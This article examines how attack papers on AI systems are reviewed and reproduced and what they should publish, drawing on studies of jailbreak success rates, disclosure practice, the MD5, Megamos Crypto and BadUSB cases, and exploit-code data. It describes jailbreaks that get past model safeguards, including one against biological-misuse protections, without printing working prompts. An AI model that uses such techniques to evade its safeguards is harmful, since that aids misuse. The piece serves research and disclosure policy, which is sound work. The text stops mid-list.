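# Peer review, reproducibility and misuse risk in offensive AI safety research

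## What reviewers ask of an attack paper, and why authors may refuse

In offensive AI safety research, researchers attack an AI system, or use one to attack other systems, to expose weaknesses. Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, inputs that make an AI model do what its safeguards should prevent. For instance, a researcher might show that a chatbot that normally refuses questions about weapons answers them when they are put in an unusual form. Other researchers build agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out one action after another, and have them try to break into test networks. Universities, AI companies and government institutes do this work because developers can fix only the flaws they know about, the same reason that has long justified security testing.

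Before a conference or journal accepts a paper, other specialists review it. They can rarely check an experiment from the text alone, so they ask for artifacts, which are any other materials that support the results, such as code, data, prompts (the inputs someone gives a model), model outputs and logs. A paper is reproducible if others can obtain its results using the text and artifacts its authors provide. Some conferences run an artifact evaluation, in which a separate committee checks that the artifacts exist, run and reproduce the results. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, expects authors to share their artifacts or explain why they will not.

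In most fields, sharing a paper's artifacts takes some effort but has few other drawbacks for the authors. The artifacts of an attack paper may include a working attack, and anything that lets a reviewer confirm that the attack works on a model also lets other people use it.

Authors vary widely in what they release. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found no usable code for 36% of them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025), in its 2026 revision, covers 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. Of these, 39% published their code, and another 11% withheld it but printed the offensive prompts. Only 7% withheld or restricted material citing security. The remaining 43% did not mention availability, so a reviewer cannot tell whether they held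 material back out of caution or neglected to share it.

### What reviewers do with the artifacts

A reviewer first wants to know whether the claim is true. Attack papers usually state it as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a study counts as having got past a model's safeguards. To check that figure, someone has to run the same attack on the same model, but companies update their models without changing the names. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 attack attempts against each of several dated versions of OpenAI's models. The attacks succeeded in 4.6% of attempts on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. They also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 and could not identify the exact model in 53 of them, none of which acknowledged the problem. If a reviewer reruns such an attack and gets a different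 rate, the authors may have made a mistake or the model may have changed. Logs with dates and version names help the reviewer tell which happened, and they are of almost no use to an attacker once the prompts and answers are removed.

Reviewers also want to know whether a new attack beats the old ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined an earlier study that had reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The first figure came from scoring the most promising of 392 answers to each harmful request, and the second from scoring a single answer. With that many tries, even a weak attack looks strong. A request that succeeds one time in a hundred will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

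The scoring can mislead too. Most studies leave it to a judge, often another AI model, to decide which answers count as harmful, and judges make mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then, on average:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two AI systems that are equally weak (α = 0.5) and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured attack success rates can still differ, at 60% and 46%. The first rate results if the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes (0.45 + 0.15). The second results if those figures are 76% and 16% (0.38 + 0.08). A reader who saw only the measured rates would conclude that the first system is less safe.

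Reviewers also need to check the list of harmful requests. In one widely used set, Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity and judged that only one clearly did. Reviewers can catch problems like these if they have the scoring code, the list of requests and detailed logs, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that published code often leaves out the calculation of the success rate.

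Anyone who builds a new safeguard has to test it against known attacks, and a poor imitation of an attack will make the safeguard look better than it is. Lent and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers, where appropriate, release proof-of-concept code with the paper. (In software security, this is code that shows a vulnerability can be exploited.) They argue that attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack from a description, while defenders, who have alerts and incidents to deal with, fall behind if they must do the same.

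### The parts of an attack paper

None of these checks requires everything the authors have. Different parts of an attack paper and its artifacts help different people. One part, the attack template, is a reusable prompt pattern into which a user can insert different harmful requests.

| Part | What it adds for a checker | What it adds for a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | A claim to test | The knowledge that a weakness exists and is worth looking for |
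| Method description | The reasoning, and enough to attempt a rebuild | A plan, for people with the skill and time to carry it out |
| Code | The settings and small choices that the text leaves out | A running attack without the work of rebuilding it |
| Attack templates | The exact inputs, for reruns and for testing defences | A pattern that serves many harmful requests and takes little skill |
| Successful examples | Evidence of what the authors counted as a success | A few inputs that work until the developer blocks them |
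| Harmful outputs | A way to judge whether the answers were dangerous or only sounded so | The dangerous content itself, without any attack |
| Scoring code | The rule by which the authors counted successes | Little, apart from a way to sort working attempts from failed ones |

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom names some of these differences. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk when it spreads, even without details. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A method description is mostly an idea hazard, while templates and harmful outputs are data hazards. The bare finding is an attention hazard, Bostrom's term for cases where merely pointing at something raises the risk, even if people could already have known about it.

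Access to the original code can make a rebuilt attack more successful. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published jailbreaks twice, once from each attack paper's text alone and once from the text and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The gain ranged from about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks to 49 for one of the most elaborate. The team chose some of the five because the rebuilt versions did unusually well, so the average gain may overstate what code normally adds.

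Those 20 points matter to someone checking the result, because without the code it is hard to tell whether the published figure was exaggerated or the rebuild was clumsy. They matter less to an attacker, who can retry an attack that works two times out of three. So withholding the code for a simple, well-described attack may hamper reviewers more than attackers. It protects more when the attack is elaborate. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that making known jailbreaks easier to run at scale may lower the barrier to misuse.

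Templates warrant more caution because people can use them without understanding the attack. There is demand for them. Google reported in February 2026 that underground services were selling access to supposedly independent AI models that actually relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

Of the parts of an attack paper that reviewers may ask for, the harmful outputs pose the most serious problem. A reviewer who never sees them has to trust the judge's verdict that the model gave real help with, say, a weapon, but publishing them in full would give that help to every reader. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025), a jailbreak paper, describes its method but states that the results were shared only among its authors and that the harmful content would be deleted when the research ended. Deletion permanently removes the hazard, along with the only evidence anyone could use to recheck the scoring later.

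### Why authors hold material back

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that got past safeguards Anthropic and OpenAI had built against biological misuse, so the researchers had strong reasons to be careful. They worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Both companies knew of the attack before publication and confirmed statements about it that appear in the paper. The paper explains the core of the attack, but to limit its spread the researchers withheld several refinements and the jailbreak strings that people had found by hand. Developing the attack took them months, and they note that less skilled attackers may struggle to implement its details.

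Some results may be too dangerous even to describe. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) discuss a research model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself. They think researchers should test such a model only in isolation and not publish it openly. They borrow the idea from the life sciences, where laboratories handle dangerous organisms under graded levels of containment.

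Most jailbreak papers fall far below that level, and their authors make different choices about what to publish in similar circumstances. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards hold up over long conversations, omits the prompts that worked. The stated reason is that earlier papers had already described the general strategies, so the exact wording could help misusers without a matching benefit to research. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which reports an attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, includes its templates with the harmful content blacked out, and only two or three steps from answers that ran to 500 or 600 words. It argues that hiding the method would bring little security, because anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack.

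Sometimes the material is already public. *Blind Compliance* (2026) analyses the language of one jailbreak and reproduces its text, on the grounds that jailbreaking communities had long shared it and that nobody could follow the analysis without it. Withholding the text would have made the paper harder to review while keeping the jailbreak from few other people.

### Between full release and refusal

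Authors can also control when material comes out and who gets it. The usual arrangements have names:

- In **coordinated disclosure**, researchers tell those who can fix a flaw first and publish after an agreed time. Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days.
- An **embargo** is the agreed period during which the details stay unpublished.
- In **staged disclosure**, researchers publish a result in steps, with the riskier parts later or never.
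- A **restricted-access artifact** sits in an archive that gives it only to people whose request the archive or the authors approve.

Coordinated disclosure can work for AI products. Before publishing *XOXO* (2025), researchers told GitHub about a flaw in Copilot, its AI coding assistant, and their later tests suggested the company had fixed it. Reporting a jailbreak can be more frustrating. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one such attempt. OpenAI's support staff thanked the researchers and passed the report on. Elsewhere the researchers got no meaningful feedback, so they wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses they found on Anthropic's papers, and one answered.

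Few authors seem to attempt coordinated disclosure. Lent and colleagues found no clear statement of it in any of the 80 papers they reviewed. Many of those papers dealt with older models such as BERT and RoBERTa, but people still use these widely, and the authors could have notified Google and Meta, which publish the official versions. Nine papers in Happe and Cito's sample described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's provider.

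### What decides whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publishing an attack helps both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which side gains more.

How much a paper helps attackers depends largely on independent rediscovery, which means someone else finding the same attack without the authors' help. A paper adds little if attackers already have the knowledge or soon will, or if they lack the skill, money or patience to turn that knowledge into an attack. Defenders may also already know of the flaw. If they do not, their gain depends on whether publication leads more people to work on a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and whether it reaches everyone who needs it at a price they will pay.

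These answers depend on the form of publication. A general description mainly helps skilled teams, whether attacking or defending, while finished code or a trained model also helps people who couldn't have built it themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe worry mainly that AI researchers have borrowed their views on openness from software security, where the factors often favour publication. Attackers search the same programs as researchers, so they may find a flaw even if nobody publishes it, and a vendor can usually write a patch and send it to users over the internet. In AI, there may be no fix. When someone uses AI to write convincing lies, for example, the weak point is the reader, which a software patch can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers can't assume the case for publishing software flaws also holds for AI, and that AI needs its own publication rules, drawing on more fields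 than computer security. They do not conclude that AI researchers should keep their work secret.

Jailbreaks fall somewhere in the middle. Lent and colleagues point out that a flaw in a language model may run all through it, so that fixing it means expensive retraining rather than, perhaps, a change to a few lines of code. But distributing the fix can be easier than with ordinary software. A company that runs the model on its own computers can protect every user at once with one change, though a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

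Someone also has to work on a fix. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards attack papers more than defence papers. If so, publishing an attack will prompt fewer people to do so than the software analogy suggests. The paper concedes that a focus on attacks can be reasonable while researchers still do not understand the main threats.

The framework also shows why hiding an attack can be worthwhile even if the attack is easy to use. Secrecy is futile only if the attack is easy to discover, and a prompt that anyone could type may still be one that nobody else would have thought of. Ease of use is a reason for holding back, because many people could exploit the attack on the day a paper appears.

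### An example with invented numbers

A simple model shows how rediscovery and the speed of a fix have opposing effects. Exposure is the number of weeks in which attackers can use a flaw and users have no fix.

Suppose that attacks begin as soon as the details are published and a fix arrives D1 weeks later, so exposure lasts D1 weeks. If the researchers withhold the details, the fix takes longer, D2 weeks, because fewer people are working on it and nobody is pressing the vendor. If attackers rediscover the flaw at week R, exposure lasts max(0, D2 − R) weeks, which is zero if the fix arrives first. All the numbers below are invented.

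| Case | D1 | D2 | R | Exposure if published | Exposure if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Early rediscovery | 4 | 10 | 1 | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Vendor told privately | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 weeks | 0 weeks |

Withholding does better whenever R is larger than D2 − D1, which is six weeks at the starting point. If the researchers warn the vendor privately and D2 falls to 5, the threshold drops to one week. Most of the benefit in the last row therefore comes from the private warning, and authors who withhold without warning anyone do not get it.

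Nobody knows R in advance, and this uncertainty weakens the case for withholding. If attackers are equally likely to find the flaw at week 1 or week 11, the average is still week 6. But with D2 at 10, the exposure is either 9 weeks or none, averaging 4.5 weeks, which is slightly worse than publishing. The average rises because early rediscovery adds many weeks of exposure, while exposure can't fall below zero however late rediscovery comes.

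If no fix is possible, publication gives 52 weeks of exposure over a year and withholding gives 52 − R, so withholding now leads to less exposure for any R above zero. Shevlane and Dafoe had this situation in mind when they warned against copying the habits of software security.

The model treats every week of exposure as equally bad, whether one criminal group knows about the flaw or everyone does. It omits how much damage each attack causes, whether attackers have the skill to use what they learn, and how long a finished fix takes to reach users. It assumes that authors publish everything or nothing. It also does not count the protection users gain from publication when they can act before a fix exists, for instance by switching a feature off. Researchers have measured some of these effects for software vulnerabilities, but attackers who rediscover a flaw seldom announce it, so R is hard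 to observe even afterwards. Finally, the model assumes that the attack works as described, and reviewers ask for artifacts so that they can check this.

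## Three security findings with details held back: MD5, Megamos Crypto and BadUSB

Researchers who withhold details of a flaw have to guess how soon someone else will work them out. In three well-known computer security cases, enough later became public to test such guesses. In each case, researchers presented a serious flaw at a conference while important details stayed secret, twice by their own choice and once by a judge's order. Nobody can observe what attackers would have done if the researchers had published everything at once, but the dates show how far a fix had progressed before the details came out.

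### A forged web certificate

When a browser connects securely to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities check who is applying and sign the certificate, and browsers trust any certificate that leads back to an authority on their built-in list. The authority signs only a short fingerprint of the file, computed with a hash function H. This is safe as long as nobody can construct a collision, which is a pair of different files, m and m′, with H(m) = H(m′). A signature on one of these files is also valid for the other.

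MD5 is a hash function from 1991 that produces 128-bit fingerprints. Researchers presented the first MD5 collisions, pairs of different inputs with the same fingerprint, in 2004. By 2007 they could make two files collide even if the files began with different text, such as the names of two certificate holders. Some certificate authorities kept using MD5 anyway. In 2008, for *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues collected about 30,000 certificates from authorities that the Firefox browser trusted. About 9,000 had MD5 signatures, and 97% of those came from one brand, RapidSSL.

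The team bought an ordinary website certificate from RapidSSL after preparing a second certificate with the same fingerprint. The second certificate was for a certificate authority of their own, so copying RapidSSL's signature onto it let them vouch for any website. Finding two files with the same 128-bit fingerprint by trial and error takes about 2⁶⁴ computations. The team's refined method can do it in about 2⁴⁹, roughly 33,000 times fewer. They ran it on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, spent $657 on certificates and succeeded on the fourth weekend.

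They presented the result in Berlin on 30 December 2008 and decided themselves what to leave out. They published an outline of the attack but withheld the improvements to the collision method, the code and the private key of the forged authority. They had also dated the forged certificate to August 2004, so that browsers would reject it as expired unless the computer's clock was wrong. This precaution mattered because the certificate would have been very hard to revoke in browsers of the time.

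The secrecy did not stop others from checking the main claim. The team posted the signed parts of both certificates, so anyone could run MD5 on them and see that the fingerprints matched. Publishing a collision is enough to prove it, which is not true of a jailbreak's success rate.

The team had told the browser makers Microsoft and Mozilla about the problem. Verisign, the owner of RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for new RapidSSL certificates as soon as the work became public. It planned to drop MD5 from its remaining website certificates by the end of January 2009 and offered customers free replacements. Another certificate authority, TC TrustCenter, said its procedures already blocked the attack, but it also began replacing its MD5 certificates.

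The researchers then released the rest in steps. A paper on the improved method appeared on 11 March 2009, ten weeks after the talk. They had not originally planned to publish the code, but did so on 16 June, almost half a year after the major authorities stopped using MD5. In *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*, the version for CRYPTO 2009, a leading cryptography conference, Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues explain that the danger had fallen and that other researchers should be able to build on the method. At the end of July, Bevand's *MD5 Chosen-Prefix Collisions on GPUs* (2009) described a version for graphics cards that ran about ten times faster. Because Bevand's work followed the release of the paper and the code, it shows how useful they were but does not count as independent rediscovery.

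Before the release, Sotirov and colleagues had estimated that a highly skilled team with experience in the field would need at least a month to repeat their work. If that was right, Verisign fixed the main vulnerability well before anyone could have done so. Other cryptographers had to wait ten weeks for the method and 24 for the code, but the paper still won the conference's best paper award.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. Better hash functions were already available, and one company issued nearly all the vulnerable certificates, so a change to its systems prevented new forgeries without any action by users. Verisign moved so fast that publishing everything on the first day might have done little extra harm. The case is stronger evidence for public demonstration than for secrecy, because certificate authorities had ignored published warnings since 2004 but acted once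 they saw a forged certificate.

### What the Flame malware adds

In May 2012, security researchers reported Flame, spyware found mainly on computers in the Middle East. Flame could pose as a Microsoft update because it had a forged signature that depended on an MD5 collision. Marc Stevens, who helped develop the 2008 attack, examined the forged certificate with a technique he later published in *Counter-Cryptanalysis* (2013). The technique can detect and partly reconstruct a collision attack from only one of the two colliding files.

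Stevens found that Flame's makers had used a variant attack unknown in the scientific literature, not the one his team had published. He judged that designing it had taken world-class cryptographers. Such a group would have had little need for his code, so withholding it for longer would probably not have stopped them.

Flame is weaker evidence of whether anyone else had the attack during the months when the 2008 team kept its method secret. The forged certificate has a start date of February 2010, eight months after the code came out. Flame's makers may have had their variant for years by then, or they may have developed it after learning from the 2007 and 2009 papers. Their different technique shows that they had their own expertise, but not that they worked independently of the published research.

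The malware also showed that the fix was incomplete. A Microsoft licensing service was still issuing certificates with MD5 signatures long after the commercial authorities had stopped. Microsoft withdrew trust from the affected certificates only in June 2012, although the 2008 warning had been very public and full details had been available for three years.

### A car immobiliser and a court order

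An immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key sends the right response. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, studied one of the most common of these chips. They list models from 26 makes that had used it, including many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars. Their interest came partly from work with the local police, who suspected that electronic "diagnostic" devices were behind a number of unexplained thefts.

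The manufacturer kept the chip's cipher secret, but the researchers recovered it from the software of Tango Programmer, a commercial tool that can add new keys to a car. They found weaknesses in the cipher, in how the chip stored new cryptographic keys, and in the cryptographic keys some carmakers chose. In tests on several cars, they recovered the secret key within 30 minutes and started the engine with a device that imitated the chip.

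The three researchers told the chip maker, EM Microelectronic, in November 2012 and planned to publish at USENIX Security in August 2013. Volkswagen heard of the paper only on 23 May 2013. It went to the English High Court with Thales, a French defence company that had licensed the cipher to the chip maker. On 25 June the court granted an interim injunction, an order that holds until a full trial, against the researchers and their universities.

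In the legal dispute, Volkswagen wanted to stop publication of the cipher, which it regarded as a trade secret. The paper's findings about weak keys and the poor way of updating them were not at issue. According to Engadget's *UK court sides with Volkswagen on security concerns over key pairing*, Garcia could have published without the secret part but refused, arguing that the public has a right to see the flaws in systems it relies on.

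Under the Human Rights Act 1998, an English court may block publication before trial only if the claimant is likely to show at trial that publication should not be allowed. Mr Justice Birss thought Volkswagen would. He inferred that the makers of Tango Programmer had obtained the cipher improperly and that the researchers should have realised it. Communications of the ACM reported that he recognised "the high value of academic free speech" but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. The researchers said they had practised responsible disclosure, an older name for coordinated disclosure. The judge called this claim "a self-justification" for what they had already decided to do.

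The lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson criticised the ruling in a paper quoted at length by barnoldlaw (2013), a legal blog. They point out that security researchers commonly give suppliers six weeks to deal with a software flaw and six months for hardware, while the Megamos Crypto researchers had allowed nine months. They also argue that the judge missed the purpose of a fixed publication date, because a supplier has less reason to act if it can always get more time. The judge accepted that the researchers were not to blame for Volkswagen's late discovery, but still criticised them for refusing a further delay.

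Carolina and Paterson also doubted that the order protected much. Anyone could buy Tango Programmer for an initial €1,000, and a laboratory could recover the cipher from the chip itself for about €50,000. The judge had accepted that people could legitimately obtain and publish the cipher in these ways without the claimants' permission. Carolina and Paterson relied only on the published judgment, and they acknowledged that other evidence might change their assessment.

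Their argument weakens the case for the injunction but does not remove the judge's concern. Getting past the Tango software's strong protection against analysis took skill and effort that a thief would not have needed once the paper was published. Verdult and colleagues observe that the first attack on a secret cipher often follows within weeks of its workings becoming public, and their paper would have revealed the cipher and the attacks together.

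### What two years of delay achieved

Verdult still gave a talk at the 2013 conference, but according to the conference page, it could not cover the technical core. He and his coauthors also posted a cryptographic hash of the withheld paper. Once they could publish, anyone could hash the original and confirm that they had written it by 2013. The hash establishes priority without revealing the contents, but it doesn't show that the attack works. The hash function must also be sound. With MD5, they could have prepared two different papers with the same hash and later produced whichever suited them.

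The programme committee had reviewed and accepted the full paper before the injunction, and the authors withdrew it afterwards. Readers, including engineers at other companies that used the chip, therefore lost the chance to check the work.

The paper appeared in August 2015, in a supplement to the 2013 proceedings. It describes the cipher in detail except for one function, which the researchers say they "deliberately omitted". Readers can follow the reasoning and assess most of the design, but they cannot run the complete cipher from the paper alone. A determined reader could still look for the missing function where the researchers found it. The omission therefore makes more work for both attackers and people checking the results, and it probably discourages the casual ones most.

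By then Verdult and colleagues understood that the industry had taken measures against the attacks that exploited badly configured chips. Those weaknesses had never been in dispute in court. The flaw in the cipher was harder to fix because only a new design could remove it, and cars already on the road would keep the old one. The researchers put the extra cost of a better chip at no more than a dollar and were surprised that carmakers hesitated to switch. The Next Web (2015) argued that the gagging order had left the problem unfixed. Earlier publication might have pushed carmakers to use better chips in new models, but it could not have repaired the cars they had already sold. Two more years of secrecy had some value for the owners of those cars if thieves did not already know the weakness.

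It is unclear whether thieves knew about the Megamos weaknesses. The makers of Tango Programmer clearly had the cipher before the researchers did, but Verdult and colleagues state that none of the commercial tools they examined could recover a chip's secret key. In 2015 The Independent's *Car-hacking scandal* reported that electronic hacking was used in four out of ten car thefts in London. That figure covers every electronic method and every make of immobiliser, so it cannot show that anyone had found the Megamos weaknesses independently.

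The order may also have discouraged other research. Carolina and Paterson predicted that foreign researchers would become less willing to work with British colleagues if an English court could block their joint papers. According to Quartz's *You can read about how to spread bird flu*, the University of Birmingham, Garcia's employer, said it was disappointed that the court had not upheld its defence of academic freedom. For a 2026 study, Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas interviewed security researchers about their experiences of legal risk. *Above the Parapets*, an article on the blog of disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of such researchers, presents the study as evidence that broad anti-hacking laws deter well-meant work. Interviews can show that deterrence happens and how, but not how many projects people abandoned. The Megamos case also depended on trade secrets, so reforming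 hacking law alone would not have changed its outcome.

### BadUSB and the code that others released

A USB memory stick contains a small controller chip that runs its own software, called firmware. At the Black Hat conference in August 2014, Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell of Security Research Labs in Berlin showed that they could rewrite the firmware of common sticks, an attack they called BadUSB. An altered stick could, for example, identify itself to a computer as a keyboard and enter commands as if the user were typing. Antivirus programs check the files on a stick but not its firmware, and deleting every file leaves the altered firmware in place.

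The researchers demonstrated BadUSB and explained the general approach, but withheld the code for reprogramming USB sticks because manufacturers had no practical way to repair the millions already in use. They did publish a more limited demonstration for Android phones.

Nohl and Lell's BadUSB finding was easier to doubt because they withheld the code. Phison, a Taiwanese company whose controllers they had studied, told Reuters shortly before the talk that Nohl had not supplied a detailed analysis to prove the finding. The company thought it hardly possible for anyone to rewrite its firmware without its confidential information. Nohl and Lell could have answered by giving Phison the code in private, and the public record does not make clear why the exchange ended in disagreement.

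About seven weeks after the talk, Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson presented their own altered firmware for a Phison controller at DerbyCon, a security conference in Kentucky, and published the code. Caudill told *Wired* that Nohl and Lell's decision to withhold their material had largely inspired the release. He argued that people who claim to have found a flaw should publish enough for others to defend against it. He also thought that well-funded organisations such as intelligence agencies might already have the ability, and that manufacturers would do nothing until the attack was available to anyone. Yet he and Wilson held back a version they were still working on, which could spread by altering files as users copied them. They hesitated to release it because of the harm it might do.

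Nohl and Lell's decision therefore kept comparable code off the internet for seven weeks. The figure is useful to authors who expect a withheld attack to stay out of reach, but it does not measure how long the flaw would have stayed hidden if nobody had mentioned it. Caudill and Wilson knew from the Black Hat talk that the attack worked, so they did not risk spending months on something impossible. In Bostrom's terms, the talk was an attention hazard. The pair's success is weak evidence that criminals would have done the same, because criminals may have less skill than two experienced researchers or easier ways to make money.

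Defenders could build some protection from a description of the attack, without waiting for the code. In September 2014 the German company G Data released a free program that asked users to approve any new keyboard before the computer accepted it. The published code helped with a more specific repair, a patch that Caudill and Wilson released in October. It made one type of Phison controller harder to reprogram, although someone who opened the stick could still get around it. But in November Nohl, Lell and their colleague Sascha Krißler reported that roughly half of the controller chips they had examined from the largest manufacturers were vulnerable. Buyers usually could not tell which chip a stick contained, because manufacturers changed suppliers without changing the product's name.

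In January 2022 the FBI warned that FIN7, a criminal group, had been mailing American companies USB sticks that pose as keyboards. These were ready-made programmable devices of a kind that security testers could buy before 2014, and they did not need Caudill and Wilson's firmware. The warning is evidence that the general idea was useful to criminals, but not that the released code was. Researchers have to compare many vulnerabilities, some with public exploit code and some without, to learn whether publishing such code usually leads to more attacks.

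## Exploit code and attacks: what data on software vulnerabilities show

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, made a comparison of this kind with 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 companies. These systems watch a company's network and raise an alert when the traffic looks like a known attack. A US security provider supplied the data from its clients, and Siddharth Bhattacharya's course summary of the paper dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007. Mitra and Ransbotham studied whether attacks depend on how the discoverer of a flaw announces it, not exploit code as such.

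### Telling everyone at once or the vendor first

In this study, full disclosure means that the discoverer tells everyone about the flaw as quickly as possible. Limited disclosure, which includes coordinated disclosure, means that the discoverer tells the vendor or security companies privately before telling the public. The US government's National Vulnerability Database supplied dates and detailed characteristics of the flaws in each group. The two groups may still differ in ways that no database records, because discoverers chose how to disclose. For example, some go public at once because a vendor has ignored them, and that vendor's customers may be easier to attack regardless of how the flaw is disclosed.

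For each day after the report of a flaw, Mitra and Ransbotham estimated how likely a company was to face its first attack if it had escaped so far. They used a Cox model, which has this general form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(bF + cX)

Here h(t) is the risk on day t, and h₀(t) is the baseline risk. F is 1 for full disclosure and 0 for limited disclosure, and X stands for the flaw's other characteristics. If b is above zero, full disclosure raises the risk by the same factor on every day.

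Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack. Attacks also spread faster between companies and reached more of them. The effect was larger when people reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers favour times when defenders are busy.

The total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure, but attacks on fully disclosed flaws began and ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis of 960 companies, found that immediate disclosure slightly increased the share of companies attacked and slightly reduced the number of attacks. Limited disclosure therefore seems to have delayed attacks more than it prevented them.

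*Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), an LSE Business Review article, argues that attackers abandon an attack once it stops working. If attacks on fully disclosed flaws end sooner, defenders have probably protected their systems sooner. Private disclosure gives defenders a head start but can also hide how urgent the problem is. The article does not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

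The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. Let A(t) be the number of attacks in week t and U(t) the share of targets that are still unprotected. The number of successful attacks is then roughly

A(1) × U(1) + A(2) × U(2) + A(3) × U(3) + …

Full disclosure moves attacks into the early weeks, when U is high, but it may also make U fall faster. Alerts record attempts, so they measure A, not U. The researchers inferred the faster fall in U from how early the attacks ended, but the attacks could also have ended early because attackers had already reached the targets they wanted, so we cannot tell from their data which disclosure route led to fewer successful attacks. They add that the harm may fall more heavily on poorer or less sophisticated groups, which a total would not reveal.

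### Exploit code that comes before the patch

Kenna Security sold software that helps organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. It commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to study what happens when someone publishes exploit code before the vendor has a patch. Kenna counts both simple demonstrations and finished attack tools as exploit code.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) examined the 473 vulnerabilities from 2019, out of more than 18,000, that attackers had demonstrably used. It tracked them until the middle of 2020, using six sources of data on attacks and repair records from several hundred organisations. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that exploit code came out before the patch for about a third of the vulnerabilities. Attacks on those flaws came an average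 of 47 days earlier than attacks on the others. Exploitation of those flaws advanced faster than repair for 12 of the roughly 15 months, compared with nine months for all 473 flaws together.

The follow-up, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), covers almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020 and repair data from nearly 500 organisations. In this larger set the average lead was 98 days and the median 90.

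For each group of flaws, the analysts drew a curve showing how much of the exploitation had occurred by a given date. The 98 days are the average distance between the two curves. Neither this figure nor the earlier one of 47 days is the time until the first attack, although the web summary of Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* says that exploitation "starts" 98 days earlier. The curves move apart over time, so a longer study gives a larger number, and Kenna's report cautions against making much of the change from 47 to 98.

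The curves in the 2021 report also measure time from the patch's release. Suppose attackers always need 30 days to make use of published code. If the code appears 60 days before the patch, attacks begin 30 days before the patch. If it appears 10 days after the patch, attacks begin 40 days after it. The first case has a 70-day lead, although the attackers worked at the same speed in both. Such a lead still harms users, because they have no patch in the meantime. But the 98-day lead doesn't show how much sooner attackers started because the code was published.

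People who publish exploit code early often say that it forces others to act. The 2021 report found no sign of this among the organisations that had to install the fixes. They took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit code had come out before the patch, compared with 53 days for other flaws. Half of the vulnerable systems were fixed after 112 days in the first group and 97 days in the second. These times are measured from when the flaw enters the public list of vulnerabilities, so part of the difference may be due to patches arriving later. The comparison also does not test whether early code makes the vendor write the patch sooner, which is what many publishers hope for. Live notes on the blog rud.is from a 2011 talk by Ransbotham and Mitra record that vendors patched flaws faster when the flaws were disclosed immediately, but brief notes from a talk are weak evidence.

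The early attacks may only have been detected earlier, not launched earlier, because makers of security products can use released code to write signatures, the patterns by which their sensors recognise an attack. Cyentia's researchers raised this possibility in 2020 and tested it in 2021. For 17% of the exploited flaws, some organisation detected an attack on the day the signature came out, so attackers had probably been active before anyone could see them. But those first-day detections made up less than 0.2% of exploitation activity. Signatures also tended to arrive later when the exploit code preceded the patch. These results make the explanation less likely for most attacks, although sensors cannot record attacks that happened before a signature existed.

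The 2021 report states that it "ruled out all other hypotheses", which is too strong because the analysts tested only two alternatives, and neither concerns which flaws have code published before a patch. Researchers may publish code early when a vendor refuses to fix a serious flaw, and attackers may find the same flaws attractive. Kenna, which supplied much of the data, also sold a product for deciding what to patch, so it benefited from evidence that exploit code is a useful warning sign. That is a reason to want other data, but it does not explain the difference between the two groups.

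### How often attackers use published code

Kenna's 2021 figures also allow a comparison between flaws with and without public exploit code. Such code existed for 6.5% of the vulnerabilities, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. The share that attackers exploited was therefore:

- with public code: 1.3 / 6.5 = 20%
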